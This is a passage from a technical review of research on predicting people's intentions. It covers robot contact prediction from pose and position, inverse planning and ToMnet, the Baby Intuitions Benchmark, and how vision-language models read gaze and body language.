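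A skeleton leaves out cues that help people predict contact. In a follow-up test, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, 2026) gave people and models the same 100 HUI360 clips, 25 of which ended in contact. People who saw a moving skeleton on a still background averaged an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the best of three pose models. Always answering "yes" would score 0.40. With the full video, people reached 0.77, because they could also see whether someone was looking at the tray or had their hands full.

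### Separating pose from position

The recurrent network performs worse when its training data comes from a different robot. On HUI360's test places, it had an AUC of 0.91 after training on other HUI360 places, but 0.84 after training on SSUP-A. These scores don't show which cues transferred poorly, because the network combines them all.

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Reference Pose Residuals*, built a model that keeps the cues separate. It uses 32 frames (2.1 seconds) of observation to predict whether a person will touch the robot about a second later.

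They first train a small network that receives only the person's bounding box and the area of their outline. These inputs show the person's position in the panorama, their apparent size and how both are changing. The network outputs a score g, and the researchers freeze the network after training.

They then train another network on the person's 17 body landmarks. It receives the landmarks' positions relative to the box, their speeds and the pose estimator's confidence in them. Its output r starts at zero for everyone, and training changes it only where doing so improves the combined prediction:

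P(contact) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁽ᵍ ⁺ ʳ⁾)

Every prediction therefore combines a part from the box and outline with a correction from pose, r, which multiplies the odds by eʳ. For one person who touched the HUI360 robot, r was 0.98, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That would raise a 10% chance to 23%, although the model's scores are not calibrated probabilities.

Freezing makes this split meaningful because, if both networks train together, one can raise its score while the other lowers its own, leaving the sum unchanged. When Yang and colleagues trained them together, the box-and-outline scores shifted a great deal but ranked people almost exactly as before. Freezing did not make predictions more accurate, so the method is useful for measuring cues, not for building a better detector.

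### What survived the change of robot

Yang and colleagues trained the model on one robot's recordings and tested it on the other's, without using the test robot's data to choose any settings. When trained on SSUP-A and tested on HUI360, the frozen network had an average precision of 0.277, and the pose correction raised it to 0.321. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.024 to 0.082. When trained on HUI360 and tested on SSUP-A, the model had an average precision of 0.129 with or without pose. The scores for the two directions are not comparable because random rankings would score about 0.167 on HUI360 and 0.030 on SSUP-A, the shares of test clips that end in contact.

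The gain on HUI360 came from each person's own pose. It disappeared when the researchers swapped poses between people recorded on the same day, or removed the landmark positions and kept only the pose estimator's confidence. Pose also raised average precision on HUI360 from 0.316 to 0.402 with a stronger frozen network, so it was not just compensating for a weak one. The change on SSUP-A with the stronger network, from 0.149 to 0.160, could be chance.

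Each part of the score can also rank people by itself. The table gives each part's AUC, first on held-out days from the robot it was trained on, then on the other robot.

| Trained on, then tested on | Box and outline: same robot, other robot | Pose correction: same robot, other robot |
|---|---|---|
| HUI360, then SSUP-A | 0.923, 0.841 | 0.911, 0.650 |
| SSUP-A, then HUI360 | 0.871, 0.733 | 0.745, 0.765 |

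Pose cues learned from the New York barrels were only moderately informative there, but they worked equally well on the indoor robot. Cues learned from the indoor robot were excellent on that robot but poor in New York. A high score on one robot therefore did not mean that the cues would transfer.

The gain of 0.044 may understate what pose offers on HUI360. The pose correction alone had an average precision of 0.436 there, compared with 0.321 for the combined score. The frozen network's scores had become less reliable than the corrections, but they varied about four times as much from person to person, so they largely determined the combined ranking. Yang and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the test results.

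Simple rules did well here too. Ranking people by the size of their bounding box in the last frame had an average precision of 0.178 on SSUP-A, higher than that of any trained model. The test favours this rule because clips of people who touch the robot end a second before contact, when the person is bound to be close. At the threshold chosen on HUI360, the rule caught 61% of the interactions on SSUP-A but raised about seven false alarms for each interaction it caught.

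Thresholds transferred worse than rankings. With a threshold chosen on the original robot, the model with the pose correction detected 4% of interactions on SSUP-A and 1% on HUI360. None of the neural networks that used the box and outline detected more than 17%. A robot using the original threshold would fail to detect nearly everyone who came up to it, so its operators would need recordings from the new site to set a new one.

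### Why a cue can change its meaning

Yang and colleagues also added a third part to the score, for head direction. It raised average precision only slightly, from 0.129 to 0.140 on SSUP-A and from 0.321 to 0.328 on HUI360. They then checked each of its 22 measurements separately, an analysis they had not planned.

With both robots, people who went on to touch the robot faced its camera more than people who did not. Measurements of facing, chosen using data from one robot, had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.86 on data from the other. Head pitch, or how far the head appears to tilt up or down, had opposite relationships to contact on the two robots. Its AUC was 0.75 to 0.81 on HUI360's training data but 0.32 to 0.38 on SSUP-A, so a model that had learned the cue indoors would do better in New York by ignoring it.

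Yang and colleagues suggest camera height as a possible cause, and geometry shows how it could work. Suppose a man whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor walks towards a robot with his head level. A camera at 0.9 metres views his face from 10 degrees below when he is four metres away and from 19 degrees below at two metres, so his head seems to tilt further up as he approaches. A camera at two metres views it from 6 and then 11 degrees above, so his head seems to tilt further down. People who touch a robot come closest to it, so the two cameras would link contact with opposite tilts even if everyone behaved the same way. Camera height has much less effect on whether the face is visible at all.

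The same cue can predict different behavior at different sites, even when the robot stays the same. In HUI360, turning the head to one particular side was associated with contact in the training places and with no contact in the test places. Yang and colleagues suspect that this reversal depends on the side from which people pass the robot. Thompson, Lew and colleagues, in *Predicting Human Intent to Interact with a Public Robot*, describe a similar difference between two university lobbies where they placed a robot photographer. People could approach it from the front or either side in one lobby, but only from the sides in the other. How well human observers predicted who would interact also depended on where the robot was.

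People also behaved differently around the two robots. Shelfy stood still, so anyone who wanted a sticker had to walk up to it. The New York barrels came to people, many of whom were sitting at café tables. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) describes how an operator might offer the barrel to someone finishing a burger. In Bu and Ju's count of 118 trash disposals, 47 began with the person waving or holding up an object, 37 with the person walking towards the robot, and 23 with the robot coming to the person.

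This difference could explain why pose transferred in only one direction. The barrel training data includes people who walk up and people who stay seated and hold something out, while the Shelfy data includes only people who come to the tray. Someone about to throw away a cup also has a full hand, whereas someone about to take a sticker usually has a free one. The study did not test this explanation, and HUI360 supplied only 164 examples of contact for training a pose network with 35,393 adjustable numbers, so the network may simply have learned that robot's surroundings too closely.

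The two datasets differ in camera, site, crowd and task, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues write that doing so would take a third dataset or carefully matched subsets of the existing ones. Two cameras at different heights on the same robot would be enough to test the explanation for head pitch.

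## Inferring goals from actions: inverse planning and ToMnet

Inverse planning assumes that people choose actions that serve their goals, and infers which goal would best explain what a person has done so far. For example, it can use a walker's path to estimate the destination, which the social force equation needs as an input. A network trained on recordings of people around a robot learns which movements tend to come before contact, but it has no model of why people make them.

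### From actions back to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, wrote the idea as Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, setting) ∝ P(actions | goal, setting) × P(goal | setting)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An observer calculates the right-hand side for each possible goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. The last factor is the base rate of each goal in that setting. The factor before it comes from a planner, a program that finds the most efficient route to each goal and, from that, works out how good each available move is for someone with that goal.

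People do not always make the best move. A noisily rational model therefore gives every action some probability and makes better actions more likely:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The parameter β (beta) sets how consistently the person chooses well. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the best action.

Suppose a woman in a square is heading either for a café on her left (goal A) or for a bank on her right (goal B), and both are equally likely at first. Each step takes her one way or the other, and a step towards her goal is worth one unit more than a step away from it. With a β of 1, she steps towards her goal 73% of the time and away from it 27% of the time. Each step to the left therefore multiplies the odds of the café by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, which is the number e. After n steps to the left:

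P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵝⁿ)

| β | One step | Three steps | Three steps, if only one person in ten goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% | 17% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 69% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Three steps make the café 95% likely if β is 1, but only 65% likely if β is 0.2. At 0.2, the observer would have to see 15 steps to reach 95%. A robot that assumes a β of 1 for someone whose β is really 0.2 will be badly overconfident, which is a reason to estimate β while the robot runs. Counting each step as two units instead of one would halve β for the same behaviour, so values from different studies can't be compared without knowing their units.

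The formula also shows when an action gives no evidence about a person's goal. While a car is close, waiting is the best move both for someone who wants to cross and for someone who wants to catch a bus, so the odds stay at the base rate. Once the car has passed and the road is clear, each further second at the kerb lowers the odds that the person wants to cross.

### How closely the models match human judgements

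Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. They showed 16 participants a dot moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares and described it as an alien heading for one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Another 16 participants saw the longest version of each path and rated how likely each goal was to have been the alien's at an earlier point.

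The team compared these ratings with three inverse planning models and a rule based only on the latest move. The table gives the correlation between each model's probabilities and the average rating, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Rating during the path | Rating an earlier point afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
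| A goal that can change after any move | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The changing-goal model did best in both experiments, but the latest-move rule came close. In the first experiment, all of the models agreed on most paths, because something that keeps moving towards an object usually wants it. The latest-move rule failed when the dot's earlier moves mattered. In some mazes, the dot went round a wall even though a gap in it offered a short cut to goal B. Its next few moves suited A and B equally well, so the rule rated the two goals about equally likely. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a dot that wanted B would have used the gap.

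When the dot then turned towards B, participants switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still rated A more likely, because its estimate also depended on all the earlier moves. Designers of pedestrian predictors also have to choose how quickly to discount earlier movements, because people change their minds at the kerb.

The experiments also show that the estimate of β depends on the model, not only on how consistently a person acts. For the same ratings of the same paths, the best-fitting β was 0.5 in the fixed-goal model and 2.0 in the changing-goal model. In a model that can't represent a change of goal, such a change counts as noise and lowers β. A low estimate can therefore mean that someone is behaving erratically or that the model leaves out what they are trying to do.

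Like the intention labels in PIE, these correlations measure only agreement with other observers.

### Adding what the person believes

The 2009 models assume that the walker knows everything about the maze. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed that assumption. In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and round a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, then turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he most wanted a third truck, the Mexican one, and had thought it might be there. His goal doesn't appear in the scene, so a method that looks only for the nearest or latest target would miss it.

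The model infers beliefs and desires together. For a single action, its equation has four factors:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × P(old beliefs, desires, situation)

The factors, from right to left, represent what the observer assumes beforehand, what the student can see from where he stands, how that changes his beliefs, and what he would then do. The factor for his action uses the noisily rational formula, with a β of 2.5 fitted to the participants' ratings.

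In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. In the second, participants could not see the three food carts and had to infer their positions from the student's search. The team also tested two simplified models, one in which the student knows everything and another in which walking takes no effort. Finally, they tested a set of motion cues with weights fitted to the ratings.

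| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, though they needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 different ones for the second. The full model's advantage is that one set of assumptions covers all three columns. Its 0.91 for desires overstates its precision, because the 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as "checks the far side, then comes back", and within a type the model's predictions had almost no relationship to the differences in people's desire ratings. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenes in which no rational walker would have behaved as shown, so the scores provide little evidence about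 erratic people.

Beliefs matter in traffic. If a woman steps out from behind a parked van, a model that assumes she knows about the approaching car must infer that she is in a hurry or expects it to stop. A model that allows for false beliefs can infer that she hasn't seen the car and is therefore unlikely to jump back.

### ToMnet

Inverse planning works only if someone has specified the possible goals, the time or effort each action takes, and what a person can see. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict other agents' behavior just by watching them.

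ToMnet has three parts, trained together. The character network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers, then adds these into a single list that describes what the agent is generally like. The mental-state network uses that list and the agent's path so far in the current episode to produce a second list, which describes the agent at this moment. The prediction network uses both lists and the current scene to output probabilities for the agent's next move and for which object it will eventually take, along with a map of where it is likely to spend time.

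The agents moved through gridworlds, small mazes of 11 by 11 squares with random walls and four coloured objects. An agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Some agents planned perfect routes to their preferred object. Others were neural networks that had learned by trial and error, and were of three types: blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these learned agents and then had to predict the behaviour of 120 others that were not in the training set.

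A few past episodes were often enough for ToMnet to predict what an agent would do. In one test, some agents incurred a large penalty for every move. After being shown an agent taking a long route to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange again from any starting point. After being shown another agent taking the closest object, it predicted that this agent would generally take whatever was near. ToMnet also divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about. One group explored mazes clockwise and the other anticlockwise, because they followed the wall on opposite sides.

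### A false-belief test in a maze

In the Sally-Anne test, a classic experiment on children, Sally puts a toy in one place and leaves, and someone moves it while she is away. A child who understands false beliefs expects Sally to look where she left it. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the test for ToMnet.

The agent could see only the five-by-five block of squares around itself. It passed its favourite object, a blue one, on the way to a star that it had to reach first. When it stepped on the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the star was within two squares of the blue object's old position, the agent saw the swap and became much less likely to turn back. If the star was farther away, the agent missed the swap and turned back as often as before.

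ToMnet's input showed the whole maze, including swaps that the agent missed. It nevertheless predicted that the agent would return to the old place after a distant swap but not after a nearby one. The general pattern held even when the training episodes contained no swaps. However, ToMnet wrongly predicted that distant swaps would have some influence on an agent that could not have seen them.

The basic ToMnet predicts only behaviour. To make it predict beliefs too, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report their estimates of each object's location, then trained ToMnet to predict those reports. The agents produced the reports from the same memory they used to choose moves, but the reports did not guide the moves. The researchers doubt that this method would scale in its present form, because people rarely tell an observer what they believe and nobody can predict a person's beliefs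 about everything.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

ToMnet's test agents came from the same kinds of population as its training agents. In *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) tested whether such networks could combine what they had learned in new ways, as infants appear to do. In a 1998 study that they cite, five- and nine-month-old babies watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the babies looked longer when the hand went left again and took the bear. Longer looking is a sign of surprise, so the babies seem to have expected the hand to go for the ball, wherever it was.

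The benchmark turns such experiments into animations of simple shapes seen from above. Each episode shows eight videos of an agent's behaviour and then a test video. Every test has an expected ending and an unexpected one. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos, so a model that merely continues the familiar movement will choose wrongly.

A model predicts each step of a test video, and its surprise is defined as its largest error on any step. If its errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 in one video and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the other, its surprise is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The model gets a point when its surprise is higher for the video with the unexpected ending, so random guessing would score 50%. Using the average error instead would have given lower scores.

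Gandhi and colleagues provided 28,000 practice episodes, which covered the individual skills but never in the combinations the test required. They then tested three networks inspired by ToMnet. The table shows the scores of the network that predicted video frames.

| Task | What a good observer expects | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | The agent goes to its usual object in a new place | 48% |
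| Several agents | A newcomer need not share the first agent's preference | 50% |
| Blocked goal | The agent takes the other object only if its favourite is walled off | 74% |
| Efficiency | The agent takes an efficient route after a barrier moves or disappears | 99% to 100% |
| Efficiency, erratic agent | An agent that wandered before may wander again | 50% |
| Tools, nothing in the way | The agent ignores a key it does not need | 100% |
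| Tools, goal sometimes blocked | The agent fetches the key only when a barrier blocks the goal | 63% |

The network found short routes very well but was poor at tracking which object an agent wanted. In about 70% of the preference trials, it predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. It used distance as a shortcut, much as models that predict crossing use the car's speed. High scores on the easier tool tasks also came from simply predicting that the agent would go straight to the goal. Another of the three networks scored only 26% on preferences because it had learned the favourite object's usual location instead of its identity.

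These failures came after the networks had done well on the practice tasks, so ordinary held-out data would not have exposed them. The comparison with infants is less certain because it relies on older studies, most of which tested one ability at a time and used livelier displays, such as real hands. The 2021 paper has no results from infants watching these animations.

A Bayesian model later succeeded on the tasks that the networks had failed. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) uses a model with one level for the agents and another for each agent's trials. This structure suits those tasks because the model can infer one agent's preference from eight trials without assigning it to a new agent. The designers supplied the structure, so the result is evidence that the right assumptions about agents are powerful, but it leaves open whether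 a network can learn them from observation.

### Beliefs or regularities in behaviour

Researchers disagree about what a network must do to count as having a theory of mind, and they apply the term to anything from goal inference to tests of reading body language. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that people understand each other without knowing what happens in each other's brains, so a model should be judged by how much it helps with prediction and planning. By that standard, ToMnet's success with false beliefs counts as evidence of a theory of mind, especially since it did not depend on having seen swaps in training.

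ToMnet could have had the same success without representing the agents' beliefs. The agents saw everything in a square window around them, so whether they saw a swap depended only on how far away it was. The network could have learned that an agent reacts to changes within two squares and otherwise carries on. When the agents had windows of different sizes, ToMnet did adjust, working out from past behaviour how far each could see. That is harder to explain with a fixed rule, but the network could still have learned a reaction distance for each agent.

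A better test would separate distance from visibility. An experimenter could put a screen between an agent and a swap on the next square, or let the agent see a distant swap down a long corridor. If the network tracks what the agent has seen, its predictions should depend on the line of sight, even though distance was always a reliable guide in training. A similar test in traffic would compare two pedestrians equally far from the car, one in the open and the other behind a van.

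Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, tries to settle what the term covers. In his definition, the problem is to learn a function f that takes an agent, or a class of agents, and returns a model m of it. The model takes a description of the surroundings and returns "insights" about the agent:

f: agents → models, and m: surroundings → insights

ToMnet fits this definition well, with its character network supplying much of f. But the insights can include an agent's most likely next decision, so an ordinary path forecaster also fits if it learns a separate model for each class of road user. Cuzzolin himself wants to exclude such forecasters, arguing that they cannot explain why a person acts.

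Most of the restrictions come from eight principles that accompany the definition. A machine theory of mind should:

- keep learning throughout its life;
- start by assuming that others think as it does;
- learn from both watching and interacting;
- combine simulation of others with explicit hypotheses about them;
- seek out evidence when it is unsure;
- handle beliefs about beliefs;
- produce several kinds of insight;
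- represent its own uncertainty.

ToMnet falls short on several of these principles because it stops learning after training and only observes. The principles describe a capable system, but they do not include a way to check whether a quantity inside it works as a belief.

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, offer a way to check whether part of a network represents a belief. If it does, changing that part should change the predicted behaviour as a change of belief would. ToMnet's lists of numbers have no separate entry for a belief, so it is not obvious which numbers to change.

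On each trip, a simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. The simulator picks a category, then a place in it that the pedestrian believes is open, and sends the pedestrian there by a route close to the shortest.

Their network estimates a walker's preferences from ten earlier trips. It combines those trips with five recent ones to estimate which places the walker believes are open, since someone who has stopped visiting a place may believe it is closed. It then predicts the destination from only these two estimates and a summary of the current path. During training, the simulator supplies the true preferences and beliefs.

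Halfway through a trip, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time for unfamiliar walkers, compared with about 4% for a random guess. An inverse planner that was given information about how the walkers choose routes reached 40%. With the whole path visible, the planner was much more accurate than the network for familiar walkers, at 93% compared with 56%.

The researchers then edited the estimates halfway through each trip. When they replaced a walker's preferences with an equal preference for every place in another category, that category's probability rose by an average of 34 percentage points for familiar walkers. Editing beliefs had far less effect. When they marked the true destination as closed and the alternatives in its category as open, the destination's probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 points for new ones. Walkers in the simulation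 never set out for a place they believe is closed, so a model that matched the simulation would have cut the probability to zero.

Doering and colleagues interpret this as a real but weak effect, and note that false beliefs are rare in their data. They also found that removing the belief part of the network altogether changed its accuracy by no more than a percentage point. This suggests that the network didn't rely much on the output labelled "belief" to predict where people go.

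They also checked the edits against the simulator by putting a simulated walker into the same altered state and having it choose a new destination. The network's top prediction matched the walker's choice in 6 to 22% of cases, depending on the kind of edit and the data. This is a stricter test than a Sally-Anne problem, because the network has to predict what an agent on the same path would do if its mental state were different.

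This check can't be done on recordings of real streets, because nobody knows the true beliefs of the people in them. Cuzzolin thinks that training on true mental states may be impossible in any realistic setting. Doering and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as whether people change their routes only after a public announcement that a service has stopped. Such a natural experiment would at least show whether the belief estimate changes at the right time.

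### How far a gridworld is from a street

The agents in these studies have no posture, gait or gaze, so the results cannot show whether a model can read intentions from those cues. ToMnet's agents are points on a grid with five possible moves, the food-truck student is a triangle, and the benchmark's agents are coloured shapes without eyes. ToMnet is also given every square of the maze and every move exactly, while a car has to rely on an imperfect tracker.

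Inverse planning could in principle include bodily cues by treating looking as an action that takes effort and provides information. A pedestrian who has already seen the car gains more by checking the other direction, which would fit Theisen and colleagues' finding that people who went on to cross tended to look away from the car. But the modeler would have to specify how likely each glance is for every combination of goal and belief. The food-truck model avoids this by giving its walker a 360-degree view, in which anything not hidden by a building counts as seen. On a street, it would treat a man looking down at his phone as aware of the car beside him.

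The timing also differs. In the café example, the observer needed three steps to be 95% sure. If a pedestrian takes half a second per step, a car at 40 km/h travels about 17 metres during three steps, more than its braking distance. Evidence from walking therefore arrives too late in many of the cases that matter most for autonomous driving.

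## Vision-language models tested on gaze and body language

Gaze could give a machine earlier evidence of a person's intentions than their path does, and vision-language models might be able to read gaze without special training. Telling one such model to check the head and gaze made no difference in the crossing tests, but the images it received were very small. Researchers have also tested these models on clear, close pictures that people find easy.

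### When the head and the eyes point different ways

In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) photographed a man sitting at a table and looking at one of two to four objects. In the congruent condition, he pointed his head and eyes at the same object. In the incongruent condition, he kept his head pointed at one object and moved only his eyes to the others. In the natural condition, he held his head however he liked.

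The 1,360 photos show him from the front and from both sides, with the objects at three spacings. A model had to choose what he was looking at from a list of the objects on the table. It answered 16 differently worded questions about each photo.

The revised version of the paper covers GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-30B, GLM-4.6V-Flash and InternLM-XComposer2. It also includes Gaze-LLE, a specialised vision network that finds where people are looking. The table shows accuracy in the natural condition.

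| Who answered | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59% | 39% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| Gaze-LLE | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| People (earlier photos) | 94% | 88% | 76% |

The human scores come from 59 people who saw an earlier set of 900 photos of two women, which the researchers consider about as hard as the newer set. People were right 89% of the time. Of 111 vision-language models tested on the same photos, 94 did no better than chance.

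In the controlled conditions, GPT-5.2 was right 45% of the time when the head and eyes pointed the same way and 28% when they didn't. The other models also did worse when the two directions differed. A model that read the eyes well would lose little accuracy in that case, because people can see where the pupils point without relying on the head.

To check whether a model used the eyes at all, the researchers compared sets of photos that differed only in where the eyes pointed. GPT-5.2 gave the same answer to every photo in 58% of the sets, compared with about 20% by chance. In half of those sets, the repeated answer was the object the head pointed at.

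GPT-5.2 therefore mostly ignored the eyes, but it was not good at judging head direction either. It scored 45% in the congruent condition, where judging head direction accurately would have given the right answer every time. GPT-4o and InternLM-XComposer2 did respond to the eyes, though they tended to choose objects near the one the head faced.

Zhang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the low scores:

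- **Image size.** People saw the photos at the same size, 448 by 448 pixels. On a sample of 100 photos, GPT-5.2 scored 39% at that size and 39% at 1,024 by 1,024.
- **Naming the objects.** A separate vision-language model located named objects with only 25 errors in 8,000 attempts. Telling GPT-5.2 the order of the objects from left to right raised its accuracy by just two points.
- **Understanding the question.** Explaining how to find the eyes and follow the line of sight barely helped any model.
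- **Reading the answers.** GPT-5.2 always replied with a single letter, so the researchers could not have misinterpreted it.

These checks don't rule out that the models had too little time to reason. The prompts told models they didn't have to report any reasoning, and step-by-step answers help with a similar task. In *Eyes on VLM*, Wang, Vuillecard and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B to mark the point a person was looking at. The direction from the head to the marked point was wrong by 48.5 degrees on average. The error fell to 33.5 degrees when the prompt took the model through the scene, the head and eyes, and the possible targets. Adding two worked examples reduced it to 30.7 degrees.

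The comparison with people is also incomplete, because no human participants saw the incongruent photos. People might find some of those photos hard too, especially the ones taken from the side. All 1,360 photos show the same man. The researchers also have no figures on how often people's head and eyes point in different directions in everyday life, but they expect small differences to be common because moving the eyes takes less effort than turning the head.

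### Training data or architecture

Zhang and colleagues suspect the training data is the main cause. In most internet photos, the head points roughly where the eyes do, so a model can learn to rely on head direction instead of the eyes. To test this, they trained Gaze-LLE further, without changing its architecture, on 70% of their 2,260 photos, including the earlier set. On the held-out photos, its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 34.2% in the incongruent condition and from 62.8% to 70.0% in the congruent one.

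Gaze-LLE can therefore learn to rely less on the head without changes to its architecture. But although its accuracy on the training photos reached 98%, most of what it learned about incongruent photos evidently did not carry over to the held-out photos, even though these showed the same people and objects. Gaze-LLE is not a vision-language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about GPT-5.2.

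*VL4Gaze* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that vision-language models can learn from gaze data. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on about 470,000 questions and answers about gaze raised its accuracy in choosing among eight gaze directions from 33% to 86%. In a smaller test of 1,000 questions, the trained model scored 85%, compared with 58% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 49% for Claude 4 Opus and 44% for GPT-5. It also kept much of its improvement when tested on video from a different dataset.

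That training may have taught the model to read head direction better without teaching it to read the eyes. The training photos came from GazeFollow, a collection of ordinary pictures on which Gaze-LLE's average error is 11.6 degrees, compared with 11.0 for one human annotator. But Gaze-LLE scored below chance on the incongruent photos, so a high score on ordinary pictures is weak evidence that a model uses the eyes.

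### Newer models on ordinary pictures

General models have improved a great deal at this kind of test. In *Eyes on VLM*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average error of 16.4 degrees on 1,000 GazeFollow photos, compared with 22.4 degrees for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 11.0 degrees for the best specialised network. For a target one metre from the head, an error of 16.4 degrees is a miss of about 29 centimetres in the plane of the picture.

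The models came closer to matching the specialised network at judging whether two people were looking at each other. GPT-5.4 Thinking had an F1 score of 0.88 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the network. Half of the pairs were looking at each other, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67.

The most recent comparison, *LookAnything* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), covers 33 vision-language models. The researchers also trained a small model of the same name on 303,000 questions about gaze. The table shows accuracy on three of the paper's tasks.

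| Model | Direction of gaze (four choices) | Target of gaze (multiple choice) | Eye contact with the camera (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% | 43% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64% | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 61% | 84% |
| LookAnything | 86% | 76% | 85% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the right direction twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models improved little at recognizing eye contact, which would matter for a car that must detect whether a pedestrian is looking at it. LookAnything had an advantage because its training questions and the test used mostly the same image collections.

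The tasks do not separate head direction from eye direction, so they can't show whether Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Sol still mistakes one for the other. Finding out would require testing these models on photos like those Zhang and colleagues used.

The distinction between head direction and gaze matters more for a robot at close range than for a car. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. A human eye about three centimetres wide then covers about 17 pixels at three metres but fewer than two at 30 metres, where head direction may be the only usable cue. A model that treats head direction as gaze would conclude that a pedestrian who glanced sideways at the car had not seen it, and that one who faced the car while reading a phone had seen it.

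### Who is watching, and who is doing what

Scenes with several people add another source of error, because a model has to connect each cue to the right person. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with short film clips in which a red box follows one person and a blue box follows another. In the gaze task, the model has to decide whether only the person in the red box is watching someone, only the person in the blue box is, both are, or neither is. Each answer is correct for about a quarter of the 896 questions, so guessing would score about 25%.

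The labels come from AVA, a film dataset in which annotators marked each person's actions second by second. AVA records that a person is watching someone but not whom, so a model doesn't have to find the person being watched.

People scored 89.6% on a sample of 250 gaze questions. The best of the 20 models, GPT-5.2, scored 47.2%, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 46.0%, but with only 250 questions that difference is too small to show which model is better. Qwen3.5-27B scored 39.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 33.2%.

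Two features of the test make these scores harder to interpret. First, the team corrected labels and removed unclear questions over 14 rounds, which raised human accuracy on the whole benchmark from 53% to about 91%. Wrong labels needed correcting, but the human score now applies to questions chosen partly because people can answer them. Similarly, people in the bottle experiments did well on the reaches that researchers had selected as readable.

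The second problem appeared when the researchers gave five models the text without the video. Four scored about 24% on gaze, as expected from guessing. Gemma-4-31B scored 46.0%, higher than its 42.0% on the same 896 questions with the video. Since the answers are balanced, the wording or order of the options may contain a clue that only this model used. The paper does not explain the result. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 without the video, so its score of 47.2% may overstate how well it reads gaze.

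In another task, models answer questions such as "What is the person in the blue box doing?" One of the three wrong options is always what the person in the red box is doing. A model that chose among the wrong options at random would pick this one in a third of its errors. Of the 16 models in this analysis, 13 picked it more often than that.

Qwen3.5-27B answered 67.7% of these questions correctly. In 45% of its errors, or about one question in seven overall, it gave the other person's action. VideoLLaMA3-7B did this on about one question in four. These models often recognised an action that was in the clip but assigned it to the wrong person. GPT-5.2 answered 76.0% of a sample correctly, compared with 92.4% for people, but the paper does not break down its errors.

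Attributing one pedestrian's posture to another could be dangerous at a kerb. If a woman leans forward to cross while the man beside her stands still, a model that assigns his posture to her will miss the sign that she is about to cross.

The way a person is pointed out to a model affects its accuracy. InternVL3.5-8B was right 59% of the time when the video had coloured boxes, 53% when the question used a description such as "leftmost person", and 39% when the question gave the person's coordinates as numbers. Coloured boxes, which Vinkestijn and You also used, worked best for all five models that Faure and colleagues compared on this task.

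### Reading meaning into empty cues

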